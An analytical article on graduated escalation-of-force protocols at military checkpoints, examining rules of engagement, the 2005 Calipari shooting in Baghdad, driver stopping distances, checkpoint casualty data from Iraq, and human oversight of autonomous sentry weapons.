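# Graduated Escalation Protocols and Misidentification: From Military Checkpoints to Autonomous Guards

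## How a warning-then-force protocol works

A graduated escalation protocol is a fixed sequence of warnings and rising force, in which a guard moves to the next step only if the last one did not produce the required response. Soldiers follow such sequences at checkpoints, in convoys and around bases, and naval crews follow them when boats or aircraft come too close. Armed sentry machines can now carry out some of the steps. The US military uses the term escalation of force (EOF) for both the sequence and any incident in which its troops use it. The purpose is to let harmless people stop or turn away before anyone shoots them. When the protocol fails, it is usually because the guard has misidentified a civilian, a friend or a surrendering person as a threat.

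A driver approaching a US checkpoint on an Iraqi road would pass signs in Arabic and English giving a speed limit, then barrels and coils of wire that narrowed the lane to slow him down. If he kept coming, the soldiers would start to signal. Graham Phillips, an Army sergeant who served in Iraq, described his unit's routine in an interview for *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a study by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic of how US troops judged threats in Iraq and Afghanistan. The soldiers first shone the laser pointers on their weapons at the ground in front of the car, then at the windscreen, which usually stopped it. If it didn't, they fired a warning shot off to the side, then a shot into the engine block, and finally a shot through the windscreen.

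At a checkpoint, these steps are tied to distance. US forces in Iraq divided the approach with an alert line, a warning line and a stop line. When a car crossed the alert line, soldiers used lights and hand signals. Past the warning line, they gave their strongest warnings, up to and including shots aimed to miss. Past the stop line, they could fire to disable the car or kill the driver. Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, an Army lawyer and former chief of operational law for the coalition force in Iraq, explained this layout in The Army Lawyer (2008): "distance equals time". He wrote that soldiers who let a car get too close before they begin have no time left to judge it, and often feel that they can only treat it as a threat.

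A driver may have only a few seconds to respond to a warning. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers nearly 17 metres a second, so a driver who first notices a signal 100 metres from the stop line will reach the line in six seconds. If he takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, he needs about 45 metres to stop. At 100 kilometres an hour he needs about 97, so he can obey only if he brakes at once. For the first 40 metres or so, while he is still reacting, his car looks exactly like one whose driver does not intend to stop.

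### What the rules allow

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how forces may use force. The baseline U.S. rules are the Standing Rules of Engagement of June 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form after a freedom-of-information request. A revision was due in 2014, but the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, still described the 2005 text.

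Under these rules, US troops may fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede the forces' mission. At a checkpoint, the hostile act may be the explosion itself, so to survive a car bomb, a soldier has to predict the attack and act on hostile intent.

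Under the rules, troops should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw, but only "when time and circumstances permit". Any force they then use may be greater than what the other side threatened, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires.

Before firing, troops also need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful military target. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reports that the Army's lessons-learned centre recognises two ways to get it: establishing that a person belongs to a known enemy group, or identifying a hostile act or hostile intent. Soldiers at a checkpoint seldom know who is in the car, so they depend on the second.

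The definition depends most on the word "imminent". The standing rules explain it mainly by stating that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and otherwise direct troops to weigh everything they know at the time. The Harvard clinic, which interviewed about 50 service members, veterans and other experts, objects that this is too vague. A Marine lawyer said, "You know it when you see it." A sergeant who had served in both wars told the interviewers that the rule depended on whether you felt that you, your men or your equipment were in danger.

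The clinic also complains that the definition is too broad, because it sets no outer limit in time. One Army lawyer said that, read literally, "it almost goes to infinity". The four earlier editions of the standing rules lacked the sentence about immediacy, and NATO's rules define an imminent threat as "manifest, instant and overwhelming". Gaston (2017) grants that a wide reading gives soldiers the flexibility to meet critical threats, but reports that in Afghanistan it led international forces to kill civilians for coming too close to a checkpoint or convoy, for running away, and for tending crops and irrigation ditches.

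The clinic points to a tighter test in the same 2005 document, in the part that governs security guards at US bases. Under that test, a person may count as an imminent threat if he has the capability to kill or seriously injure and demonstrates the intent to do so. This would help a patrol watching a farmer with a spade more than a soldier at a checkpoint, where any car might hold a bomb and the soldier must again infer intent from the driving. NATO's wording has the same weakness there. If a speeding car twenty metres away is a threat, it is an instant one, but neither definition helps the soldier judge whether it is a threat. The standing rules' chapter on maritime operations likewise acknowledges that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases.

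### Two versions of the 5 Ss

American soldiers learn the sequence as the "5 Ss". Two different lists go by that name, and Bagwell sets out both.

| | Older version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Begins when | The soldier observes a hostile act or hostile intent | The soldier observes or "perceives" a hostile act or hostile intent |
| 1 | Shout: order the person to stop | Shout: voice, hand signals, air horn or loudspeaker |
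| 2 | Show: display the weapon and readiness to use it | Shock: dazzling laser or spotlight |
| 3 | Shove: push back, restrain or detain | Show: load and aim the weapon |
| 4 | Shoot a warning shot | Split-second reassessment of the threat |
| 5 | Shoot to eliminate the threat | Shoot: warning, disabling or deadly shots |

The older list comes from peacekeeping and riot control. In the textbook case, a squad stands between two ethnic groups while an angry, apparently unarmed crowd shouts and throws rocks. The crowd is clearly threatening the squad, but the soldiers don't know how much force will stop it, so the list starts with low levels of force. If someone threatens death or serious injury, the soldiers may skip the steps.

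In Iraq, insurgents wore no uniform, so US troops had to work out who was a threat. In the spring and summer of 2005, they killed or wounded many civilians at checkpoints and around convoys. The corps headquarters in Iraq responded with new guidance that changed the purpose of the sequence. By 2007, under its rules card, soldiers were to use escalation of force "to determine whether hostile act/intent exists".

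In the older version of the protocol, a warning puts mild pressure on someone the soldier has already judged dangerous, and if it fails, the soldier learns only that he needs more pressure. In the later version, the soldier uses the driver's response to the warning to judge whether the driver is dangerous. A warning that never reaches the driver therefore does far more harm in the later version, because the soldier will treat the lack of response as evidence of a threat.

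Training did not keep up with the change. Soldiers still learned to begin the sequence only after recognising hostile intent, but they were ordered to use it to find out whether hostile intent existed. Trainers tried to resolve the contradiction by adding the word "perceived", which left soldiers to work out how perceived intent differed from actual intent. Bagwell proposed dropping the old name and calling the new procedure the Threat Assessment Process. It would start whenever someone came close enough to raise the slightest suspicion, since a flag or a spotlight hurts nobody. The soldier would get the person's attention, communicate what the person had to do, and then decide whether the threat was real. He could use the signals in any order, because soldiers trained on a fixed sequence learn to "try and fail" at each step before moving to the next. If he decided that the threat was real,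 he would go straight to the level of force that suited it.

### What an ignored warning proves

The later version relies on the inference that someone who ignores a clear warning is probably hostile. An Army lawyer explained the reasoning to the Harvard clinic. If the car keeps speeding, the soldier assumes that the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose, and so presumes that the driver means harm.

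How strong this inference is depends on two numbers that the soldier does not have: how many of the approaching drivers are hostile, and how many harmless drivers fail to respond. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

odds of hostility after an ignored warning = odds before it × (share of hostile drivers who ignore it ÷ share of harmless drivers who ignore it)

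Suppose, for illustration, that one driver in 1,000 is an attacker, that attackers always ignore the warning, and that 5 per cent of harmless drivers miss it. Out of 1,000 cars, one attacker and about 50 harmless drivers will fail to stop. A driver who fails to stop is therefore about 20 times likelier to be an attacker than the average driver, but the chance is still only about 2 per cent. If better signs and lights cut the share of harmless drivers who miss the warning to one in 1,000, the chance rises to about half. An Army officer told the clinic that nine times out of ten, the people who came too close to his unit "just weren't paying attention", which fits the first case better than the second.

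The inference holds only if four things are true of the encounter. The clinic's interviewers collected examples of harmless drivers for whom at least one of them was false.

1. The signal arrives. Some drivers did not hear warning shots over the radio or the wind from an open window. One was looking at a mobile phone, and another was driving without his glasses.
2. The driver understands it. Some had never met a checkpoint and did not know what the soldiers wanted. A laser on the windscreen or a shot from an unseen rifle carries no instruction, and a frightened driver may take the shot for an ambush and speed up.
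3. The driver can obey in time. One car had faulty brakes. The driver's speed, and the distance at which the first signal reaches him, can make compliance impossible even when the car is sound. A driver who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital could have stopped, but had a strong reason not to.
4. The guard sees the response and reads it correctly. A driver may brake late or swerve aside. On foot, a person may run, which looks like compliance with an order to leave and also like guilt.

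Bagwell accepts much of this. He blames failures of communication for many of the cases in which soldiers mistook innocent civilians for threats, and he treats non-compliance as a significant sign of hostile intent only if the person understood the command. If the soldier cannot communicate with the person, non-compliance doesn't show whether they are hostile, but he must still decide whether to use force. Other cues can help. Suicide car bombers in Iraq nearly always travelled alone, so several people in a car, especially children, suggest a family. Hidden hands suggest a threat. Bagwell also lists nervousness, sweating and shifty eyes, but these seem much weaker evidence, since a harmless person facing loaded rifles is likely to show all of them.

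A shooting can be lawful even when the protocol has failed to prevent a mistake. According to Bagwell, a soldier is justified in shooting if a reasonable soldier in similar circumstances would have seen a threat, even if the driver turns out to have posed none. After US soldiers shot dead Nicola Calipari, an Italian, in Baghdad in March 2005, the Army's investigator found no negligence, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service.

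### Mistaking who someone is, and mistaking what they mean to do

An error of identity is a mistake about who or what the target is, as when a soldier takes a civilian for a known insurgent or an air-defence crew takes a friendly jet for an enemy one. An error of intent is a mistake about what someone is about to do. A soldier at a checkpoint may correctly see that a middle-aged man is driving an old saloon car towards him, but wrongly believe that the man means to attack.

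Warnings help correct mistakes about a person's intent, because they give the person a chance to do something an attacker would not do. They do little to correct mistakes about identity unless the person can prove who he is, as when an aircraft's transponder returns the right code to an electronic challenge. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the Pentagon's lessons-learned office, concluded in 2013 that misidentification was the primary cause of the civilian casualties that forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that it often began when they wrongly perceived hostile intent.

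One error can lead to the other. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer whom the Harvard clinic cites at length, argued that the broad definition of "imminent" had shifted troops from judging conduct to judging appearance. A soldier who has already decided that a man looks like an insurgent will interpret the same late braking differently from one who hasn't.

### Who decides when the guard is a machine

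A machine can take over any step in the sequence, whether noticing the car, sounding the horn, judging the response, or firing. Engineers and lawyers classify these systems by what the human does at the last step.

Under human authorisation, with a human "in the loop", the machine may detect, track and warn, but a person must approve each use of force. Under human supervision with a veto, or "on the loop", the machine selects its target and fires unless a supervisor stops it. Under full autonomy, nobody reviews the individual engagement. People decide beforehand where to put the machine, when to switch it on and what it should treat as a threat. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the term covers both supervised and fully autonomous machines. A border sentry gun could in principle run under any of these three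 arrangements with a change of settings.

In practice, human authorisation and a human veto differ in their default action, which is what happens when no answer comes or the answer is unclear. A protocol has one default for when the driver doesn't respond and, once a machine is involved, another for when the operator doesn't. Suppose a car is six seconds from the stop line and the operator needs eight seconds to interpret the image on the screen. If the gun needs his authorisation, it doesn't fire and the car arrives, whatever it is carrying. If he has only a veto, the gun fires before he has finished assessing the image, and his silence in effect counts as approval.

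Authorisation can also be a weaker check than it sounds. An operator who sees only a box on a screen labelled "non-compliant" cannot tell whether the driver heard the warning or had room to stop, and will probably agree with the label. A fully autonomous system can assess the four conditions only through what its designers could measure in advance. A sensor can easily measure speed and distance, but it is harder to detect whether a driver understood the warning. A program that sounds a horn, waits three seconds, flashes a light, waits three more and then fires would follow the try-and-fail ladder that Bagwell wanted soldiers to unlearn. It would also lack the split-second reassessment unless someone had found a way to code it.

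## Baghdad, March 2005: the shooting of Nicola Calipari at a blocking position

On the evening of 4 March 2005, a US machine-gunner on a slip road in Baghdad fired on a Toyota Corolla bound for the airport and killed Nicola Calipari, a senior Italian intelligence officer. Calipari had just recovered Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whom kidnappers had held for a month. The shots also wounded Sgrena and the driver, Andrea Carpani, another intelligence officer. The soldiers had warned the car with a spotlight, a laser and a burst of gunfire into the grass before they fired at it. The Army cleared the soldiers.

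Brigadier General Peter Vangjel's team investigated the shooting for the US Army alongside two Italian representatives, General Campregher and Ragaglini, a foreign ministry official. They could not agree on what had happened, so each government published its own report. The Army posted a censored version of Vangjel's report on 30 April, but outsiders could recover the deleted passages from the file (Williams and Tyson, 2005, *Italy Disputes U.S. Report on Agent's Death*). An Italian blog then published the uncensored text as *Verbale Calipari* (2005). Its satellite measurements of the slip road make it possible to check whether a driver could have obeyed the warnings in time.

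### Eighty minutes at a fifteen-minute post

Bad weather that evening forced the US ambassador, John Negroponte, to travel by road to the base beside the airport, a trip he usually made by helicopter. The embassy therefore asked the Army to keep other traffic off the airport highway, which the military called Route Irish. At about 7 pm a National Guard infantry company received orders to block four of the ramps leading onto it. Second Lieutenant Nicolas Acosta took over one of them, Blocking Position 541, at 7.30 with two Humvees and six other soldiers. His company commander, Captain Michael Drew, expected the job to last no more than 15 minutes.

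According to the timeline in *Verbale Calipari*, the ambassador's convoy left central Baghdad at about 7.45 and reached the gate of the base at 8.10, but nobody told Acosta. The artillery unit escorting the convoy was new to the area. Its duty officer had trouble with the internet phone link he had been using to talk to the infantry battalion, and he did not try the radio. Drew asked at least twice for permission to pull his men out, because he thought that staying in one place for more than 15 minutes invited an attack. At 8.30 headquarters told him that the convoy would pass in about 20 minutes. When the Toyota arrived at about 8.50, the soldiers had been on the ramp for 80 minutes, although the convoy had been inside the base for 40.

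The soldiers had reason to be nervous. A bomb had killed two men from their battalion on the same road two nights earlier, and insurgents had attacked the six-mile highway 135 times since November, according to *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, Sophie Arie's comparison of the two national reports. That day the soldiers had also received radio alerts to look out for two car bombs, one black and one white. Years later the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported a claim, from documents released by WikiLeaks, that Sgrena's kidnappers had phoned the Iraqi interior ministry and described her car as a bomb. The gunner, Specialist Mario Lozano, responded through his lawyer that soldiers received a list of suspect cars whenever they took up a checkpoint. Vangjel's team recorded only the alerts about the black and white cars, and found that none of the seven soldiers knew the Italians were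 coming.

Carpani believed the road to the airport was open. He was on the phone, telling a colleague waiting near the airport that everything was going fine.

### Spotlight, laser, machine gun

Acosta had used landmarks on the ramp to mark two lines. The Alert Line was at the concrete abutment of an overpass, and the Warning Line was at the second lamp post beyond it. His men had learned their rules as "shout, show, shove, shoot", a shorter variant of the 5 Ss. That night "shout" meant the spotlight, "show" meant a green laser aimed at the driver, and "shove" meant warning shots. "Shoot" meant shots to disable the car and then, if necessary, to kill.

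Lozano stood in the turret of the Humvee that blocked the ramp, with a three-million-candlepower spotlight in his left hand. He saw the Toyota at about 140 metres and lit it before it reached the Alert Line. Sergeant Luis Domangue, in the second Humvee, shone the laser on its windscreen as it reached the line. Lozano shouted at the car to stop, which the investigators called "a fruitless effort". At the Warning Line, he fired two to four rounds one-handed into the grass beside the road. Then he dropped the light, took the gun in both hands and fired again, moving his aim from the ground beside the car up towards its engine.

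Eleven bullets hit the car, six of them along its right side and two through the windscreen. Carpani said into the phone that someone was attacking them, and he braked and curled up in his seat. Calipari died a few minutes later. The investigators estimated that the firing lasted about four seconds and that the car stopped no more than seven seconds after crossing the Alert Line.

### How much time the driver had

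Vangjel's team found that the car was doing about 50 mph, or 80 km/h, as it crossed the Warning Line. At that speed a car covers about 22 metres a second. The distance it needs to stop has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The investigators did not measure Carpani's reaction time or his braking. If he took 1.5 seconds to react, as assumed earlier, and then braked hard at 5 metres per second squared because the road was wet, the car would have travelled about 34 metres before he touched the brake and another 50 while he braked, or 84 metres in all. On a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the total would have been about 69 metres.

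The lines were 35.9 metres apart. The car would have covered that distance in 1.6 seconds, barely longer than the reaction time.

| Signal | Distance from Lozano's Humvee | Time to reach it at 50 mph | Where an obedient driver would stop on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight, when Lozano first saw the car | About 140 m | 6.3 s | 56 m short of the Humvee, 26 m past the Warning Line |
| Laser, at the Alert Line | 118.8 m | 5.3 s | 35 m short of the Humvee, 48 m past the Warning Line |
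| Warning shots, at the Warning Line | 82.9 m | 3.7 s | At the Humvee |

A driver who first noticed a signal at the Alert Line and did exactly what the soldiers wanted would have started to brake about two metres before the point at which Lozano fired. To Lozano, he would have seemed to be ignoring every signal. He would have stopped about 35 metres from the Humvee, close to the 38 metres at which the Toyota stopped with eleven bullet holes in it.

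Only the spotlight came early enough for the driver's reaction to show before the shooting started. If Carpani had reacted to it at 140 metres, he would have crossed the Warning Line at about 36 mph and slowing, which an alert gunner might have noticed. The warning shots came too late to show whether he would respond, because Lozano fired at the car immediately after them. A driver needs a second and a half to respond to a shot, and by then the Toyota would have been within 50 metres of the Humvee and little more than two seconds away. Lozano could either wait to see whether the warning had worked or fire while he still had room to stop a car bomb.

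The layout would have made it hard for ordinary drivers to stop in time too. Three weeks later, a radar gun operator clocked 57 vehicles at the same spot, on a dry road. They averaged about 45 mph at the Alert Line and slowed to about 25 mph for the curve further down the ramp. At 45 mph a car needs roughly 59 metres to stop in the dry and 71 in the wet. Yet on 4 March the soldiers had turned back between 15 and 30 cars, many with screeching tyres, and none had gone more than a few metres past the Alert Line. Those drivers must have seen the light well before the line, or come down the ramp much more slowly than the traffic recorded by radar.

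Acosta needed about 84 metres between the lines for a car doing 50 mph on a wet road. He had 36 metres, which would have been enough only if something on the approach had slowed cars to about 29 mph before they reached the Alert Line.

### No written procedure, and the signs in storage

Soldiers at a checkpoint stop a car, search it and let it through, while those at a blocking position turn every car back, as far away as possible and ideally without any contact. Acosta had been told to run a blocking position, but the Army's chapter on training, which the same blog posted as part of *Verbale Calipari* (2005), found no written procedure for one at any of the three levels of command above his company. The division and brigade did have checkpoint manuals. The division's called for warning signs far enough out for drivers to react and barriers to slow them down, and the brigade's suggested signs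 at least 100 metres in front.

Acosta's men had learned the job from the air-defence unit they replaced in February, watching for a week and then working under supervision for another. That unit used a spotlight and a laser but no signs, and normally held a position for 10 to 15 minutes. Acosta's men had trained on blocking positions only for armoured bus runs after curfew, when civilians were not supposed to be driving. On 4 March they used the same method in the early evening, with ordinary traffic on the road.

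The company had about 25 signs, which had been in storage since around 12 February. Some told drivers to stop and wait until a soldier called them forward. Others, made for the backs of military vehicles, told drivers to stay back 100 metres "or you will be shot". Someone was supposed to cover the last part with tape, but nobody had done so by 4 March, and the signs were still in storage. The soldiers thought the signs would have made little difference, because in their experience signs worked poorly by day and worse at night. They may have been right about the average Iraqi driver, but Carpani did not know there was a roadblock ahead and could have learned of it from even a badly worded sign.

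The investigators also found that one man routinely handled both the spotlight and the machine gun. The battalion accepted this practice but gave no specific training in it. Lozano was judging the car's speed and its driver's intentions while aiming a light with one hand and a gun with the other. To shoot accurately, he had to drop the light, the signal that had worked all evening.

Vangjel's team wrote that the spotlight and laser "may not be the best system from a civilian point of view". They recommended rotating warning lights and sirens as a more "driver friendly" early signal. This would deal with a weakness that the distances don't show, since a dazzling beam carries no instruction. The team also recommended:

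- spike strips, temporary speed bumps or wire to slow or stop cars before a soldier has to fire at them
- separate signs for closed roads and for checkpoints, with international symbols for foreigners
- permanent signs on highway overpasses, warning of possible checkpoints ahead
- a review of the practice of giving the gunner both the light and the weapon
- a public campaign to explain checkpoints to drivers, with leaflets at places such as car-hire offices and border posts
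- written procedures for blocking positions, drawn up with an eye to what an Iraqi driver would see.

Speed bumps and overpass signs would have added the most to the time budget, because speed bumps slow the car and the signs warn the driver hundreds of metres earlier. A siren helps only if the driver hears it in time. The team wanted soldiers to keep cars "as far away and as quickly as possible", but did not specify a distance.

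Much of this advice was not new. Human Rights Watch had raised civilian deaths at checkpoints with US commanders after the fall of Baghdad in 2003, and the commanders replied that they had identified the problems and were correcting them. A senior officer of the Third Infantry Division, which was in charge of Baghdad again in March 2005, had listed signs and barriers among the lessons of the invasion. In October 2003 Human Rights Watch again asked for lights, large signs in Arabic and a public information campaign. Its military analyst, Marc Garlasco, accused the Army in 2005 of using "untrained troops" and of passing the soldiers' risks on to civilians. "Untrained" is too strong for a unit that had already carried out more than 1,000 traffic controls, by Arie's account, although it fits the narrower task of blocking a road. The complaint about signs and speed bumps is harder to rebut, because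 the Army's own investigators recommended both.

### Two reports on the same seven seconds

The Italian representatives published their 67-page report on 2 May. The two sides differed on four matters:

| | US Army | Italian representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 50 mph at the Warning Line, faster than any other car that evening | A normal speed, already falling on the approach to the ramp |
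| Warnings | Spotlight, laser and warning shots, all before the fire that hit the car | No signs, and a light only seconds before the gunfire |
| Coordination | Advance notice might have prevented the shooting | The Italians had no duty to give notice, and it would not have changed the outcome |
| The scene | Soldiers moved the vehicles to take Sgrena to hospital and to reopen the ramp | Moving them made a technical reconstruction impossible |

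Both sides relied on witnesses for the car's speed. In April the newspaper l'Unità (2005) reported from leaked findings that the inquiry had not established the speed. The soldiers put it at about 80 km/h and the survivors at under 40. The final US figure relies heavily on Staff Sergeant Michael Brown, a New York police officer trained in estimating vehicle speeds. The Italians objected that the soldiers' estimates ranged from 50 to 80 mph and that fear had influenced them. Arie reports that Carpani and Sgrena said the car began to slow from about 70 km/h when it was still about 1,200 metres away. But Vangjel's team recorded Carpani's own estimate as 70 to 80 km/h when he left the main road for the ramp, which is close to what the soldiers said.

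The Army's measurements do not fit its own account of the car's speed. The Toyota stopped 44.8 metres beyond the Warning Line. Braking hard from 50 mph takes about 36 metres even on a dry road, which leaves 9 metres, or four-tenths of a second, before the brakes went on. In that time Lozano would have had to finish his warning burst, drop the spotlight, swing the gun across and hit the car. Carpani would also have had to react, since the investigators found that he braked only after bullets began to strike. If one to two seconds passed between the first warning shot and the braking, the car was doing roughly 30 to 42 mph at the line. Alternatively, it was doing 50 and Lozano fired his warning shots well before the Warning Line, which would have given Carpani even less time to respond to the light. The survivors' figure of under 40 km/h also fits badly, because at that speed the car would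 have taken more than eight seconds to get from the Alert Line to where it stopped. The soldiers thought it took seven at most, though people under that much stress are poor judges of a second or two.

The Italian investigators called the car's speed "irrelevant", according to The Washington Times (2005). Their view was reasonable, because even at 35 mph a car needs about 48 metres to stop on a wet road, and the lines were only 36 metres apart.

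The accounts of the warnings differ less than they appear to. Arie reports that Carpani said the light and the gunfire came only seconds apart. By the Army's figures, the car reached the Warning Line about two and a half seconds after Lozano first saw it, so Carpani's account and the Army's can both be true. *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2005) reports that Sgrena and Carpani said they saw no light until the car came under fire. Carpani was talking on the phone while driving round a wet bend, and could easily have missed two seconds of light. *Absentia Trial Resumes in Calipari Killing* (Democracy Now!, 2007) reports that Italian ballistics experts later concluded that the soldiers had given no warning, but bullet holes are poor evidence of whether anyone had shone a spotlight.

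What happened after the warning shots is less certain. A US sergeant who spoke Spanish with Carpani at the scene said Carpani told him that he had heard shots, panicked and sped up. The Italians replied that the sergeant had misunderstood. If the sergeant understood correctly, shots meant to stop the car made Carpani speed up, and the soldiers saw him react as a bomber would.

Vangjel's team concluded that "prior coordination might have prevented this tragedy" (JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent [US DOD]* (2005)). About 20 minutes before the shooting, the Italian general waiting at the airport had told his American aide that it was best if nobody knew Sgrena was coming, and the aide took this as an order to keep quiet. The Italians answered that nobody in Iraq had to report their movements before the 11 pm curfew, and that a roadblock that was safe only for people who had called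 ahead was dangerous in itself. They also pointed out that US commanders knew Calipari was in Baghdad, since he had quarters on an American base (The Irish Times, *Italian report on Baghdad killing rejects US findings*).

The Italians' argument is stronger. For 40 minutes, the Army had failed to tell Acosta's men that the ambassador had arrived, and a message about Calipari's Toyota would have had to reach the same seven soldiers. Most Iraqi drivers had no contact who could even have tried to pass on such a message.

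The two sides agreed that the failure to preserve the scene had damaged the inquiry. Soldiers drove both Humvees to the hospital and moved the Toyota to clear the ramp. The brigade commander arrived two hours later and had the car put back. Its reported position comes from photographs taken before the soldiers moved it. Nobody collected the cartridge cases. The Italians could not understand why nobody had marked where the car stopped, since two of the soldiers were police officers. They also said that one of the unit's duty logs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch called this the destruction of evidence.

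### Who was responsible

Vangjel found that Lozano had complied with the rules of engagement. Lozano had seen the car as a threat, used the light first, and fired to disable the car without meaning to hurt anyone in it. His unit had had refresher training on the rules a month earlier and heard them again before each patrol. Vangjel also thought inattention highly unlikely, because the soldiers had been turning cars back all evening and Lozano had only recently taken over in the turret. Lieutenant General John Vines, who had ordered the investigation, accepted the recommendation against disciplinary action, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005).

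The US embassy in Rome thought the Italians had avoided an obvious question, which was why the soldiers had fired on only this one of the 30 cars that came to the position. It raised the question in a cable of 9 May, which the New Zealand news site Scoop later published in *Cablegate* (2005). Vangjel's team had already answered that Carpani did not expect a roadblock, and that he was on the phone, listening for threats through a half-open window and driving on a wet road while two excited passengers talked behind him. None of this made him hostile, and by the soldiers' count of 15 to 30 earlier cars, one harmless driver in every 16 to 31 failed to respond that evening. At that rate, soldiers at any blocking position on a busy road will eventually fire on a driver like him.

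The Italians did not accuse Lozano of murder either. They found no sign of intent, and thought that tension, inexperience and stress had probably made the soldiers react "instinctively and with little control", according to the embassy's translation in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2005). They added that the lack of clear formal rules made it difficult to hold any individual responsible. That lack of rules had also helped to cause the shooting. Italian officials told the ambassador that they had stressed the lack of intent to discourage prosecutors, who they believed could pursue only intentional killings of Italians abroad. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi nevertheless told parliament that the absence of intent did not rule out negligence.

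Lozano's trial opened in Rome in 2007 without him. Shortly before it began, he told the New York Post that he had fired in self-defence, according to JURIST's *US Iraq soldier named in Italian agent's death...* (2007). Later that year, the court ruled that Italy had no jurisdiction.

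## Iraq, 2004 to 2009: what 14,000 checkpoint and convoy incidents show

US troops in Iraq reported 13,963 incidents at checkpoints and around convoys between 2004 and 2009, including the Calipari shooting. Nobody was harmed in most of them, but in the rest, soldiers killed far more civilians than insurgents, usually after giving several warnings.

### Who counted, and how

The largest set of figures comes from nearly 400,000 US military reports on events across Iraq, which WikiLeaks released in October 2010. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, read the checkpoint and convoy reports by hand and counted 681 civilians and 120 insurgents among the dead. Truthout's *Iraq*, a reprint of the Bureau's article, gives a total of 832 deaths including Iraqi soldiers and police. Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010), which used the same research, gives 834. About 30 of the dead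 were children. Another 2,218 civilians were wounded, and 13 coalition troops died in similar incidents.

Soldiers wrote these reports about their own shootings, and they sometimes got the facts wrong. In January 2005 a patrol in Tal Afar shot dead Camille and Hussein Hassan in their car. A bullet also hit 11-year-old Rakan Hassan in the spine and paralysed him, but according to the log, all six children in the back were unharmed.

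*Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* (2010), IslamWeb's reprint of an Al Jazeera article, points out that units also rarely updated their reports with what they learned later. In July 2007, soldiers in Baghdad fired on a black BMW that had not responded to hand signals, a laser, a paintball gun or warning shots. The car caught fire, and the soldiers reported ammunition exploding inside it. The dead appeared to be a man, a woman and two children. Nobody tried to identify them, so it is impossible to say whether they were civilians or insurgents.

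In its own count, the military command in Baghdad recorded more than 600 incidents over eight weeks in early 2006, about 10 a day, according to Stars and Stripes, the US forces' newspaper. The count included cases in which soldiers warned a driver without firing. About 5 per cent of incidents led to an Iraqi civilian's death and 11 per cent to an injury. More than 70 per cent happened in daylight, so darkness cannot be the main reason drivers missed the signals.

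The two counts agree quite well. The leaked logs contain 4.9 civilian deaths per 100 incidents, close to the command's 5 per cent, although the command counted incidents with a death rather than deaths. The logs are probably incomplete, because they record nearly 300 civilian deaths for 2005, while the command's own figures came to about 350, as Alastair Macdonald (2006) reported for Reuters.

Neither count shows whether the soldiers had reason to fire. The best source for that is a set of Army investigations that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Thomas Gregory (2019) reviewed 154 of these reports in *Dangerous feelings*. Investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 cases (77 per cent) and broken them in five. In another 16, the findings were missing or the Army had redacted them.

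Those findings rest largely on the soldiers' own accounts. ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* (2007), a list summarising the files, notes in case after case that nobody took a statement from an Iraqi witness. In one file from March 2005, the typed conclusion is that a patrol near Kalsu had followed the rules when it killed a driver, but someone wrote by hand on the same page, "Proper escalation of force not used."

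By October 2003 the military had announced the results of five investigations into civilian deaths, clearing the soldiers in all five. Human Rights Watch (2003) re-examined two of the cases and found evidence of excessive force in both. In one, soldiers had fired on an unmarked Iraqi police car that was chasing criminals. A witness said the soldiers killed one officer after he got out with his hands up, shouting that he was police. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but a finding that soldiers acted within the rules does not mean that the protocol worked.

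### Why harmless people did not stop

The files contain many reasons for failing to comply that had nothing to do with hostility.

| Reason | What happened | Signals that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sight | In May 2006 a man driving home from his son's funeral with his wife passed a queue of stopped cars at about 60 mph | Red flags, a flare, a tracer round | ACLU |
| Distance and noise | In October 2005 Ali Salem Gaber, 22, was in a lorry parked by the road at 1.45 am. The investigator doubted that anyone could hear a shout from 200 metres | A spotlight, then shots at the tyres | ACLU |
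| Deafness | In several incidents, none of them fatal, soldiers fired warning shots at men who were deaf or nearly blind | Shouted warnings | IslamWeb |
| An ambiguous signal | In April 2006 a van in Mahmudiyah began to move after a soldier shone a light to keep it where it was | The light, then a warning shot | ACLU |
| An unmarked closed road and a rush to hospital | In May 2006 soldiers in Samarra killed Nahiba Jassim, who was on her way to a maternity hospital, and her cousin | Disabling shots | IslamWeb, ACLU |
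| Mental illness | In February 2005 a man who often begged near a convoy route in Mahmoudiya ran too close to the vehicles | Not stated | IslamWeb |
| Drink | In May 2006 a lorry driver approached an observation post. Soldiers found two empty gin bottles in the cab | Sirens, lights, hand signals, warning shots | ACLU |

Some of these causes lay with the soldiers. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq in January 2006, told Stars and Stripes that the shouting always bothered him because most of his soldiers could not speak Arabic. The investigator in Samarra asked for a check that signs showed which roads were for coalition vehicles only, and for barriers that would force cars to weave. The man returning from the funeral came to a checkpoint that had been set up about a minute earlier. Global Policy Forum, a research group critical of the occupation,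 says that sudden or hidden checkpoints are the most dangerous because drivers cannot see them in advance.

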